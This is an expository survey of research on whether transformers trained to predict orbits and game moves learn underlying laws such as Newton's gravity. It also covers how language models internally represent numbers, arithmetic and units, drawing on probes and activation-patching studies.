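Predicting an orbit also doesn't require knowing the force. Dividing F by the planet's mass, m₁, gives the planet's acceleration, Gm₂/r², which doesn't depend on m₁. As long as the sun barely moves, a heavy planet and a light one that start from the same place at the same velocity follow the same path. The planet's acceleration can be calculated from its positions, but its mass and the force on it can't, so a network that only predicts positions doesn't need either.

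### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a network has learned by looking at how it learns something new. Any learner has to guess beyond its data, and its inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to guess. A physicist who knows Newton's laws makes guesses that depend on masses, positions and velocities, and a network that has learned the same laws should do so too.

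The test starts from a postulated world model, which is a set of possible states and a rule that assigns a state to every input. Vafa and colleagues make up many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, meaning that they train it a little further, and then compare the copies' predictions for other inputs. They don't measure accuracy, because several answers are compatible with the data. When the answers are 0 or 1 and there are finitely many states, they measure two probabilities:

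$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid\text{same state}\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB}=P\big(\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x')\mid\text{different states}\big)$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is a copy's prediction for the input x. R-IB measures whether the network respects state and D-IB whether it distinguishes states.

For example, suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR ends at position 3. Each dataset assigns 0 or 1 to every position at random, and four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

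| Copy | R (position 2) | RRL (position 2) | RR (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions for R and RRL agree in three of the four copies, so R-IB is 0.75. A perfect learner would score 1. Comparing R and RRL with RR gives eight pairs of predictions, three of which differ, so D-IB is 0.375. A perfect learner would score about 0.5 on D-IB, because two random labels coincide half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both because a network that always predicted 1 would give matching predictions for sequences in the same state, as it should, but also for sequences in different states.

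The state of a solar system is continuous, so for orbits the test measures how similar two predictions are. It then compares the result with that of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

### An accurate network without a law of force

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets that don't attract each other. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text (a token). The predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999). A hundred steps ahead, their mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

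The network did badly on the inductive bias probe. Copies of it fine-tuned on 100 small datasets often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the correct answers. They rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest had length 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The network only had to learn that the force points towards the sun and falls with the square of the distance, but its predictions were still poor. An oracle that looked up the two most similar known states did well with the same number of answers.

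They then fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in 9,000 other systems, plus two moments from each of 1,000 test systems. Those two moments supply the factor m₁m₂, which the positions alone don't reveal. Finally, they ran symbolic regression on the network's predictions for five random samples from the test systems:

| Source of the predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
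|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Sample 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Sample 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Sample 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. They also hardly vary, because the cosine of a sine or of another cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1. The simulated orbits range in size from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the sun), which alone changes the true force by a factor of about 20,000. The fourth formula adds a length to the inverse of a mass. A search that checked units would have rejected it, but the network's predictions would have been just as bad.

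When Vafa and colleagues applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search works. They say the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. It seems more likely that no short formula fits that function, so the search returns a different poor approximation each time.

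The planets' hidden masses don't explain the failure either. In a second experiment, each system had two bodies of comparable mass, so both moved noticeably and their paths contained information about both masses. The formula from that network was $m_1e^{-r}$, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

### Legal moves without the board

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in two simpler worlds, the board game Othello and a walk along a line of up to five positions, like the counter above. Transformers trained on sequences of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. On the line with five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

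On Othello, the fine-tuned copies were more likely to confuse two different boards if the boards allowed the same next moves. A network can predict legal moves correctly without the exact position of every tile.

The scores should be read with some caution. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on Othello, higher than the trained transformer's scores. Yet the trained transformer was much better at learning new facts about the board, judging which colour had more tiles with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the untrained one. Vafa and colleagues report that higher scores go with better results on such tasks across the networks they tested, but, as this pair shows, a network with a low score may still have learned a lot about the board.

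### Newton's formula from a network with Newton's other laws

A network had already led researchers to the right formula three years earlier. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of data on the sun, the planets and their larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network computes an arrow for each pair of bodies. It applies the arrow to one body and the exact opposite to the other, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the arrows on each body and divides by a trainable number that belongs to that body:

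$$\text{acceleration}=\frac{\text{sum of the arrows}}{\text{the body's number}}$$

This is Newton's second law, so the arrows act as forces and the numbers as masses. But doubling every arrow and every number would leave every acceleration unchanged. ReLU networks have the same rescaling freedom. Lemos and colleagues removed it from their model by fixing the sun's number at 1, which in effect made the sun's mass their unit.

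Symbolic regression on the arrows then tried over a hundred million formulas, and the best one had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. The learned masses were wrong by about 9% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it can be estimated only from the body's pull on others.

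Lemos and colleagues say they got the result only because they had built so much into the network. They gave it a place for a force and a place for a mass, and training filled in the values. This shows that a network can contain such quantities, but not whether it would learn them without being given places for them.

### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that much weaker assumptions are enough. They attribute the transformer's failure to three design choices, the first of which is the bins. Each bin is about 0.014 AU (two million kilometres) wide, and the network represents it by a list of 768 numbers that are random at first. Nothing in those initial lists indicates that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, so the network has to learn this from the data. When Liu and colleagues tested the trained network that Vafa and colleagues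 had released, a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate from its list with an R² of only 0.86. A network can't calculate r without accurate positions.

In small experiments with sine waves, they found that the error of this internal map followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. This is only a partial explanation, though. The network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have represented them well in some form, perhaps one that a linear probe can't read. Liu and colleagues concede that this is possible.

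The second choice is the training objective. A network that receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers doesn't need to learn a map, but Vafa and colleagues had found that it predicted less well. Each prediction becomes the next input, so small errors accumulate, and in Liu and colleagues' trials the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training largely fixed this. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

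Even then the network didn't represent forces precisely, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the third choice, the number of past positions it can use. Newton's laws need only two. If Δt is the time between positions and **a** is the current acceleration, then

$$\mathbf r_{\text{next}}\approx 2\,\mathbf r_{\text{now}}-\mathbf r_{\text{before}}+\mathbf a\,\Delta t^2$$

Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units that make Gm₂ equal to 1, with Δt = 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would bring it to (1.020, 0.199). Adding the acceleration, (−1, 0), times Δt² = 0.04 moves this point to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to about 0.0001. When the network has only two positions, calculating the acceleration is the easy way to predict the next one. A hundred positions cover much more of the ellipse, so the network can continue the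 curve, and errors in individual positions tend to average out.

To find out which method a network used, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations at many stages. Some probes looked for the force and its components, others for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation. These are the approximate R² values:

| Positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
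| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

In this experiment, the networks with long contexts predicted later positions more accurately, even though they represented the force less precisely.

The result for two positions depends on Gm₂ having been set to 1 for every orbit. The acceleration therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to infer a star's mass. If the star in the example were twice as heavy, the same two positions would be followed by (0.940, 0.199), and the network would need a third position to tell the two stars apart. It learned Newton's law for a single star in a single system of units.

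High R² values for the force may also come from accuracy alone. Rearranging the equation above gives

$$\mathbf a\approx\frac{\mathbf r_{\text{next}}-2\,\mathbf r_{\text{now}}+\mathbf r_{\text{before}}}{\Delta t^2}$$

This is a weighted sum, which is what a linear probe computes. If the activations contain both input positions and an accurate prediction of the third position, a probe can recover the components of the force from them, regardless of how the network made the prediction. The probes also found the size of the force, which is not such a sum. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and made no causal interventions.

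Kepler's laws can appear in a similar way. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated positions and velocities, whose internal oscillations had frequencies proportional to orbit size to the power −1.4991. Kepler's third law gives −1.5. Oscillations with the same frequencies as the planets' orbits must follow this law, whether or not the network computes a force.

### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

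Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the test itself. Fine-tuning changes the network, so a bad result afterwards may come from the fine-tuning and not from what the network had learned before. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of predicting the force in 50 sets of unfamiliar systems:

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
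|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

After full fine-tuning, the activations contained less information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This could explain why the model predicted forces poorly for our own solar system. It fits the other test less well, because Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning on 9,000 systems whose stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and the formulas were still wrong.

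Internò and colleagues also show that fine-tuning can err in the opposite direction, by teaching a network the quantity being tested for. A linear probe found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy in a network that predicted simulated supernovae badly. After full fine-tuning, the same network's estimates of that energy had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values.

The probe on the unchanged orbit network is good evidence that the activations contained information about the force, since probing the input positions gave a much worse result. It is weaker evidence for Newton's law. The average error of 24.5% is large, and symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 1/r² plus another term in r and m₂, whereas the true law multiplies 1/r² by both masses. The probe result also doesn't settle whether a network uses the state when it learns a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues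 were asking, because the force could be readable from the activations even if fine-tuning doesn't use it.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) also got a poor result with fine-tuning in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained a transformer of nearly the same size on 100,000 orbits and fine-tuned it on 25 forces per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions on a scale where 1 is exactly right and 0 is off by a right angle, and the average was 0.337. The average rose to 0.544 when the network used positions relative to the star and trained on how each body's representation changes over time. Adding an independent planet that exerts no force on the first disrupted the forecasts.

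Christou and colleagues also trained the network to output each body's angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit, in addition to its position. Over five runs, this reduced the average squared error of the forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 AU². But the runs varied a lot, and angular momentum did better than the control, a quantity that isn't conserved, in only three of the five. More accurate forecasts also weren't always more consistent with the physics, since angular momentum drifted more in the forecasts of the network with the lowest position error than in those of a less accurate one.

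### From orbits to large models

These experiments show that a network can make near-perfect predictions without learning a law of force that it can apply to new tasks. They don't show how common this is in large models. The orbit networks had only one task, for which ellipses are enough. A large model trains on many kinds of data, and a quantity that helps with several of them might be worth computing even if no single task requires it. Large language models are also trained on textbooks that state Newton's law, but that doesn't guarantee they will apply it to a list of unlabelled numbers.

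Vafa and colleagues tried this on a small scale with three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet around a sun at the origin, along with the size of the force at ten of them. The researchers called the force values "outcomes" in the prompt and didn't mention force. In one example, the outcome at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun, r², is 728 there, so the outcome times r² is 0.0212. By Newton's law, this product is the same everywhere on the orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is 656.5, so the outcome should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

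Most of the models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law from them. But the test covered only five solar systems, and it can't distinguish a model that failed to recognise the force from one that recognised it and made mistakes filling in 440 numbers.

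## How language models represent the size of a number

The language models in that last test received every position and force as text. A numeral in a model's input is a string of characters, so its value isn't among the numbers that the first layer receives. The model has to reconstruct the value before computing with it, and researchers disagree about how the network represents it.

### From a numeral to tokens

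A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. As with the bins in the orbit network, nothing initially places the embedding for 570 near the one for 571.

Tokenisers cut numerals in different ways. According to Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, LLaMA and PaLM give each digit its own token, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every number of up to three digits. Here are three ways to cut 1234567:

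| Scheme | Tokens |
|---|---|
| One digit at a time | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 |
| Up to three digits, from the left | 123 · 456 · 7 |
| Up to three digits, from the right | 1 · 234 · 567 |

When a tokenizer splits numbers into three-digit groups from the left, the same token can stand for different amounts. The token 123 stands for 1,230,000 at the start of a seven-digit number, but for 12,300 in 12345, which is split into 123 · 45. A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the value of the whole number can't be available before its last token.

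The direction of the cut also matters for addition. If the sum of 567 and 678, 1245, is cut from the left into 124 · 5, the model has to produce 124 first, although its digits don't line up with those of 567 or 678. Cutting from the right gives 1 · 245, and 245 is what remains of the sum after removing the thousand. Singh and Strouse put commas in the numerals to force GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to use tokens cut from the right, and both models became much better at arithmetic.

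### Digits, magnitudes and waves

The simplest code would be a direction in the space of activations along which numbers increase. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, looked for one in LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B, using numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Their probe has the form

$$\log_2 x\approx \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h+b$$

where **h** is the vector of activations at a number's last digit, **w** is the direction and b is a constant. The probe is linear in the activations, but it predicts a logarithm, so moving one step along the scale doubles the decoded number.

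The predictions correlated very closely with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half of the decoded numbers were within 1% of the right one. Both results are possible because the logarithms in the test span about 30 units. A typical error of 0.1 would give an R² of about 0.9999 but make the number wrong by 7%. That is accurate enough to estimate a number's size but too imprecise for exact addition, which Mistral-7B could mostly do with four-digit numbers.

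The mistakes that models make suggest that they store numbers digit by digit rather than as a single magnitude. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when a model gets a sum such as 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, its answer is more often like 633 or 823, with one wrong digit, than a near miss such as 831 or 834. Noise in a single magnitude should produce near misses. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of Llama 3 8B's errors were in a single digit. When two numbers differed in only one digit, the model also chose the larger one about equally often whether that digit was the units (94%), the tens (97%) or the hundreds (92%). With a single magnitude, a difference in the hundreds should have been much easier to detect.

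Levy and Geva therefore proposed that each digit t has its own position on a circle:

$$\mathrm{circle}(t)=\big[\cos(2\pi t/10),\ \sin(2\pi t/10)\big]$$

Each digit can be represented as an angle on a circle, with neighbouring digits 36° apart and 7 at 252°. Probes for these circles recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. This is surprising for Llama 3, which has a separate token for every number up to 999 and so never needs to split them into digits. Digits also resist noise. A 1% error can turn a stored magnitude of 120 into 121, but a small error in a digit's angle leaves the nearest digit unchanged.

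A related proposal is that models represent numbers using waves, called Fourier components. A component that repeats every ten numbers is the same for 8, 18 and 108, so it identifies the last digit. A component that changes slowly indicates a number's rough size. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, examined GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning it to add numbers up to 260. For 15 + 93, some parts of the network raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. These clues can be combined to find the answer, since 108 is the only number between 103 and 112 that ends in 8.

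These waves contributed to the model's answers. Zhou and colleagues removed selected waves from the two steps in each transformer layer, attention and the MLP (a small network that processes each token's vector separately). The model stayed accurate when they removed slow waves from attention or fast waves from the MLPs. This suggests that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly supplies its remainders. The model acquired the waves during earlier training on general text. A network that learned addition from scratch had no such waves and was less accurate, but it reached perfect test accuracy when it started with the pre-trained embeddings.

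Waves in the embeddings are weak evidence by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They show mathematically why a peak need not be usable. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with the even numbers 0, 2, 4, … embedded as 0, 1, 2, … and the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, … as 1, 2, 3, …. The embeddings of odd numbers are higher by 1 on average, which produces a peak at period 2. But 1 and 2 have the same embedding, so no threshold can separate even numbers from odd ones. In practice, an LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could recover the last digit only from the transformer.

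### Adding 27 and 45 on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine a magnitude and several waves in one code. They approximate the activations for a number a by

$$\mathbf h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big]$$

where C is a matrix fitted to the model. With a single period, the numbers would lie on a helix, going round a circle while also moving along a line. With four periods there are four circles, which share the line. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle:

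| Part of the code | 27 | 45 | Sum | What the sum indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, period 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | the answer is even |
| Circle, period 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | dividing by 5 leaves 2 |
| Circle, period 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | the last digit is 2 |
| Circle, period 100 | 97.2° | 162° | 259.2° | the last two digits are 72 |
| Line | 27 | 45 | 72 | the rough size |

The circle with period 100 would be enough for this sum if it were perfectly accurate. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10. The line matters for sums of 100 or more, because 117 has the same angle as 17 on all four circles.

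A network stores cosines and sines, not angles, so it can't add the angles directly. It could use the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

On the circle with period 10, 27 has a cosine of −0.309 and a sine of −0.951, and 45 has −1 and 0. The identity gives (−0.309)(−1) − (−0.951)(0) = 0.309, which is the cosine of 72°, the angle of the sum 27 + 45 = 72 on this circle.

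Kantamneni and Tegmark traced these steps in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. GPT-J first represents each number as a helix at that number's token. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copies both helices to the last token of the problem. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. It is still unknown how the MLPs combine the two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the identity above, but could not isolate that calculation.

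The evidence for the helix itself comes from interventions. Researchers gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with those for the right one (activation patching). At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Patching in only the nine-term helix raised it by 7.21, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09. On some other tasks (multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0), a general-purpose nine-coordinate summary of the activations worked better than the helix, so the models probably encode something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

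### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied some of the same models and concluded that the models use no general method of addition. They looked at individual neurons in the MLPs. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all answers in that range. Suppose that a second neuron raises answers between 140 and 160, and a third raises answers ending in 8. Then 158 gets three increases, while 148, 155 and 168 get two each, so the right answer gets the highest score even though no single neuron computed it.

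Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for good performance on each arithmetic operation. They matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules such as "the result lies in this range" or "the first number is even". Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. They defined the rule categories themselves, though, and counted a neuron as following a rule if its overlap with the rule exceeded 0.6.

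The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could take its input from the circle with period 10, and one that responds to a range of answers could take its input from the line. The accounts differ mainly on whether the model forms one code for the whole answer before it scores the candidates. Patching with the helix for the sum succeeded in GPT-J, which suggests that it does. The same helix had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the method they describe could be one of several that a model uses together. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that models with one token per digit may work differently, since the addition method taught in school works on separate digits.

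### One value in two notations

A good representation of a number's size should be the same whether the number is written as 570 or 5.7 × 10². Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested this in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. From one layer of Mistral-7B, a linear probe could predict the logarithm of numbers in both notations with an R² above 0.998. The median error in the numbers themselves was about 2.3%.

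That doesn't show that the model uses one code for both notations. A probe trained only on ordinary numerals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary numerals. Training on both may have found a direction that happens to work for each. Probing was also less accurate on text from real scientific papers, with a median error of 19.06% and an R² of 0.51. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a paper may lie in different parts of the activation space.

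They then asked the models which of two numbers was larger, with one number in each notation. They also trained a probe to predict the answer from the activations at the end of the question. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Asked directly | Probe | Asked after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
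| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| Average of all seven | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 |

The gap between the first two columns exaggerates the models' failure, because the probe had trained on 8,000 comparisons and the models saw only one example. Llama-2-7B chose whichever position had been correct in that example, regardless of the numbers. More examples helped every model, and fine-tuning on the same comparisons removed most of the gap. So the original models had the information but mostly lacked a connection between it and the answer. Size helps too, since GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, scored 94.2% with one example.

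Adding the probe's error to the loss during fine-tuning raised the average further, to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1 did slightly worse. This suggests that a clearer internal comparison leads to better answers. But Yuchi and colleagues did not change the activations while a model was answering, so they can't tell how the model uses them.

### Logarithmic spacing and Weber's law

A person who can only just tell 100 g from 120 g will need about 240 g to notice a difference from 200 g. This is Weber's law, and psychologists often explain it by supposing that the mind stores magnitudes on a logarithmic scale, where 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1000. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether language models store magnitudes this way too.

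Cacioli measured the distances between activations for 26 numbers, 19 durations (from a second to a year) and 14 lengths (from a metre to 1000 km). In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, logarithmic spacing fitted the distances better than even spacing for all three kinds of magnitude in each of the 16 later layers. This agrees with the result of Zhu and colleagues, whose probe predicted logarithms, although Cacioli describes them as having found linear spacing and presents the new result as settling the disagreement.

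Logarithmic spacing didn't guarantee correct comparisons. Llama correctly picked the larger of two quantities, such as three dozen and twenty-eight, 78.5% of the time, and Mistral did so 74.8% of the time. For durations and lengths, both scored between 47% and 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Cacioli cautions that mixed units may explain the chance scores, because comparing 1 year with 200 days also requires a conversion. The activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less alike than those for different durations in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test in a single unit if this happened, but didn't. The spacing may also partly reflect the unit words, since people describe short times in seconds and long ones in years. The chance scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can have a good scale for durations and fail to use it. Mistral's result on plain numerals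 is stronger evidence. It had the same logarithmic spacing as Llama, yet it scored 50.0% on questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, against Llama's 99.9%. The wording of the question may have contributed to this gap.

### Giving the model the value directly

Some researchers supply the value as a number so that the model doesn't have to reconstruct it. In xVal, which Golkar and colleagues proposed in 2023, all numbers share one token, and the model multiplies that token's embedding by the value. Zhu and colleagues mention xVal as a way to remove errors at their source.

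Storing a value as one coordinate next to a constant 1 works poorly over a wide range. RMSNorm turns (200, 1) into (1.41, 0.007) and (300, 1) into (1.41, 0.005), which are almost indistinguishable, so someone has to standardise the values first.

Later encodings borrow from the codes that models learn by themselves. As Fu and colleagues note in *Convergent Evolution*, Zhou and co-workers showed in 2025 that building Fourier components into the input makes arithmetic easier to learn. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) combines them with a logarithm:

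$$\mathrm{num}(x)=W\phi(x)+\mathrm{MLP}\big(\log_{10}(|x|+1)\big)+e_{\text{sign}}(x)$$

Here φ(x) contains the cosine and sine of 2π|x|/T for periods T that are powers of ten, from a thousandth to a trillion. The matrix W is learned, and the last term distinguishes positive from negative numbers. Going from 375 to 376 changes the logarithm by 0.001, but it moves the number by 36° on the circle with period 10. The size therefore comes from the logarithm and the digits from the circles. The result can replace the numeral's tokens or supplement them. In both cases the encoder receives 375 whether the next word is "metres" or "feet".

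### Whether a decodable value is a used value

Zhu and colleagues carried out the clearest test of this. They gave Mistral-7B the sum 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activations at one digit of 5678 with those from a run in which the first number was 9999:

| Digit whose activations they replaced | Model's answer | The answer is the sum of |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
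| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

A probe can read the whole number from the activations at its last digit. If the model had used the value there, replacing it with 9999 would have changed the answer to 11233, but only the answer's last digit changed. A probe can also read the number from the activations at the words that follow it, but replacing those activations had almost no effect, except at the last token, where the model prepares its answer.

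Pushing the activations at that last token along the probe's direction affected the answer. In the best case, the model gave a larger number 73% of the time, though an increase of any size counted as a success. With 2936 + 3519, the answer rose from 6455 to 12515. When Levy and Geva tried a similar linear change aimed at a particular number, they got that number less than 1% of the time.

Changing a digit on its circle was more precise. Moving the 7 in 375 to the opposite side of the circle should turn the number into 325. In Llama 3 8B, such changes gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. So the digit code has some effect, but the many failures suggest that the model also stores the number in other ways, or passes it on before the layer that Levy and Geva changed.

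Cacioli's interventions suggest the same about logarithmic magnitude. In an early layer of Llama, moving the activations along the magnitude direction affected comparisons about four times as much as moving them in random directions. In a later layer, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, it affected them only 1.2 times as much. The magnitude direction itself is uncertain, because a probe with 4,096 coordinates can fit 26 numbers perfectly in many ways. The later layer might also use magnitude in a form that a single direction misses.

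A model may not use a value that a probe can decode, even when the decoding is nearly perfect. For addition, intervention experiments support digit and helix codes better than a single magnitude. The evidence comes mostly from whole numbers below a few thousand and from models with at most 8 billion weights, so larger models may well use other codes.

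## How language models combine numbers with units

A model can represent 110 and 1.2 accurately and still give the wrong answer when asked whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The units reach the model as separate tokens, and it has to combine each one with its number. It could convert both lengths to the same unit, but there are other methods, some of which work only most of the time.

### 110 cm against 1.2 m

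Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models thousands of questions like this one. They describe how close each comparison is by a margin. If r is the number and s is the size of its unit in metres, then

$$\text{margin}=(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s_1-\log s_2)$$

In base-10 logarithms, the numbers in 110 cm and 1.2 m differ by 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96, and the units differ by −2. The difference in units slightly outweighs the difference in numbers, so the margin is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04. The minus sign means that 1.2 m is longer, by a factor of 10^0.04, or about 1.09.

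Sasaki and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights each. The numbers in the questions ranged from 0.001 to 10,000. Three sets of questions used metric lengths, imperial lengths and metric masses, and two more mixed metric and imperial units.

All seven models were accurate when the margin was large and became much less accurate as it approached zero. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the model studied most closely, the drop was clearest for margins within 0.2 of zero, where one quantity is less than about 1.6 times the other. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be the hardest, and imperial lengths were generally harder to compare than metric ones. That could be because imperial units are rarer in the training text, or because their conversion factors, such as 12 and 1760, are more awkward than powers of ten.

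The drop near equality doesn't show how the models make the comparison. A model that converted both lengths correctly but represented the results imprecisely would also fail when the lengths were similar.

### Predicting which answer a model prefers

To distinguish between possible methods, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly a model prefers one answer, using the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two answers' tokens. They then fitted simple linear formulas to this preference on 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others. If the model's preference depends on some feature of the question, a formula that uses the feature should predict it well. These are the shares of variation (R²) that the formulas explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths:

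| What the formula uses | All comparisons | Margin within 0.2 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The number difference and the unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the signs of those two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| A large set of simple cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

The formula with the signs depends only on which number is larger and which unit is larger. It makes the same prediction for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, because in both cases the first number is larger and the first unit is smaller. The right answers are different, so a model that relied on these signs would get one comparison wrong.

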